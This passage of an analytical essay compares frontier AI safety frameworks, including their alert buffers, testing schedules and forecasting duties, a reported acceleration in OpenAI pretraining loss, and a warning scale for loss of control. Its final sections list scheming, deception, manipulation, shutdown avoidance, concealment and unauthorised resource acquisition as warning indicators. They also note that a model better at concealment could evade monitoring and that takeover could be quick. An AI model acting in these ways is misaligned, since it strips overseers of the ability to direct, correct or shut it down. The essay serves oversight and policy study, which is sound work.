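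Google's policy also allows it to test more often or move the alert thresholds when faster progress has made the buffer too small, but doesn't require it to do either. The policy contains no figure for the buffer, the time between tests or the expected rate of progress, so an outsider can't check whether a buffer is large enough.

Google DeepMind (2024) used firmer wording in the first version, saying it would run the tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". It also aimed to test after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 ties the full assessment to the first external release of a new frontier model, and calls for another on a later version of the model only if it has changed enough to undermine the earlier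 judgment.

Some of the current provisions could lengthen the preparation time or shrink the buffer. Google may wait until a model reaches a critical level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always know in advance which ones will suit. In the invented example, that would start the five months in October instead of May. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges it still far from the critical level, Google may also reset the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the first setting was too cautious, but a delay would hurt the company making the judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies too much on internal judgment.

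The main improvement is the new *tracked capability levels*, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. These levels trigger some safeguards earlier.

Google's threshold for accelerated AI research is harder to anticipate. A model crosses it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than the historical rate. Any buffer based on that rate is already too small by the time anyone can confirm the speedup.

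### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy originally included a numerical buffer. The 2023 version set it at six times in effective compute and required tests after every fourfold increase. A model just short of the alert level at one test could have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for preparing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an example of a normal pace. At that pace a factor of 1.5 lasts about ten weeks, and at twice the pace about five. So even the numerical buffer left little time unless the safeguards were already well advanced.

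The company removed the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about "the precise buffer we should require". It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after initial training from three months to six, because frequent testing had interfered with thorough testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current level.

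The argument about immature science is only partly convincing. Not knowing how large a buffer should be is a reason to make it larger, but a precise figure that nobody can defend may give false comfort.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has neither a numerical buffer nor a testing interval tied to compute. Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. Unlike the compute rule, a calendar schedule lets models advance further between reports when progress speeds up.

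Anthropic still uses an explicit forecast in one threshold. It will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it would "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so ninefold annual growth would become 81-fold. Counting expected acceleration lets the company act before it can measure the acceleration. In July 2026, however, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing overall rate would not count, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be.

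Crossing this threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in others. It reasons that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That may well be right, but it means the warning signal has no fixed response.

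### OpenAI and the EU Code of Practice

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a tighter schedule than either rival's. It also called for forecasts of how risks would develop, so that safeguards would be ready in time. Version 2, from April 2025, sets "indicator thresholds" on automated tests. A model that crosses one may already have reached a dangerous level, so the indicator is more like a check of the model's current state than like Google's alert threshold.

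The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most direct forecasting duty. The code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. They must also allow a safety margin for improvements made after an assessment and for tests that miss some of what a model can do.

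The advantage of a dated forecast over an unpublished buffer is that someone can compare it with what happened. If a company's models repeatedly pass a tier before the start of its predicted range, its buffers are probably too small. The Code doesn't require the forecast to be accurate, though, and a very wide range would be hard to prove wrong.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The speed of progress is the term in the buffer formula that developers control least, and it may have changed abruptly in 2026. During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, each company would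 adopt common limits and not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. In a fit with two straight lines, loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

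Suppose that OpenAI had adopted a limit on loss just before the break, with six months between tests and six months to prepare safeguards. (The limit and both periods are invented.) On the older trend, the buffer would be 0.022 × 1 year = 0.022. At the new rate, loss falls that far in

$$\frac{0.022}{0.156} \approx 0.14 \text{ years},$$

or about 51 days. A model just short of the alert level at one test would pass the limit more than four months before the next. By the time the safeguards were ready, loss would be 0.134 beyond the limit, a distance that would have taken six years at the old rate.

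It is much less certain how far this carries over to dangerous abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though the post is skeptical of this.

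Even if the break is real, it may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the jump is catching up, and the rate should fall again. A buffer would still have failed, because it has to be large enough for the fast months, whatever causes them.

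A more serious difficulty is that other measures don't show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a later METR note about two capability indices, ECI and MCI, that stayed on trend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. A buffer measured in loss might therefore have failed even if one measured on either index held.

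Capability can also rise with little change in loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An alert based on loss would not have gone off. Much of the gain came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

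The choice of measure also matters for Anthropic's doubling rule. The rule concerns overall capabilities and excludes a speed-up that comes mainly from extra computing power, so the sevenfold acceleration in the OpenAI data isn't enough to show whether a company in that position would have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar split earlier, when reasoning models arrived, with three of its four measures speeding up and the other showing no change. A cautious developer would keep a separate buffer for each measure, act on whichever runs out first, and recalculate the speeds after every new model, though this would cause more false alarms.

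### Indications and warning for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring what models actually do, whereas capability tests measure what they could do. It uses a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. The analyst lists in advance the *indicators*, which are behaviours that might precede the threat, and then looks for *indications*, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

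The threat here is loss of control, which the EU Code defines as a risk from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The institute proposes seven indicators: scheming; manipulation; deception; competent pursuit of a goal the model's designers didn't intend; self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or concealing errors; unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as extra permissions or restricted interfaces; and drift, in which a model gradually loses its alignment over successive deployments.

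Reports of these behaviours determine a warning level:

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, signs of strategic concealment, measurable harm |
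| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective |

The scale gives engineers and officials a common vocabulary and lets them agree in advance on a response to each level. The institute's two tabletop exercises, in which participants worked through an imagined incident, exposed gaps in what people knew about the consequences of losing control. The exercises did not test whether the scale's indicators appear before a loss of control, or how long before.

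Such a test would be hard to run. The institute calls loss of control hypothetical, so there are no full cases from which to calculate a detection rate. The false alarm rate is also unknown. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research and deployed products, which would put the world at level 2 at least, but nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs without leading to loss of control.

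The levels also depend on how closely people monitor the models. If companies double their monitoring, they will probably report more incidents even if their models haven't changed. A model that gets better at concealment could lower the count while becoming more dangerous. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time for the levels to rise one by one. Barrett and colleagues describe a wider range of views in the literature, from slow accumulation to a quick, overt takeover, in which the level could jump from 2 to 5 with no useful warning.

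Developers could already run a smaller test by recording how often each indicator appears in tests before a model's release, then counting incidents per million uses afterwards, with the same monitoring for every model. If models that show an indicator more often before release don't have more incidents afterwards, that indicator predicts even minor failures poorly, and there would be little reason to rely on it for major ones.
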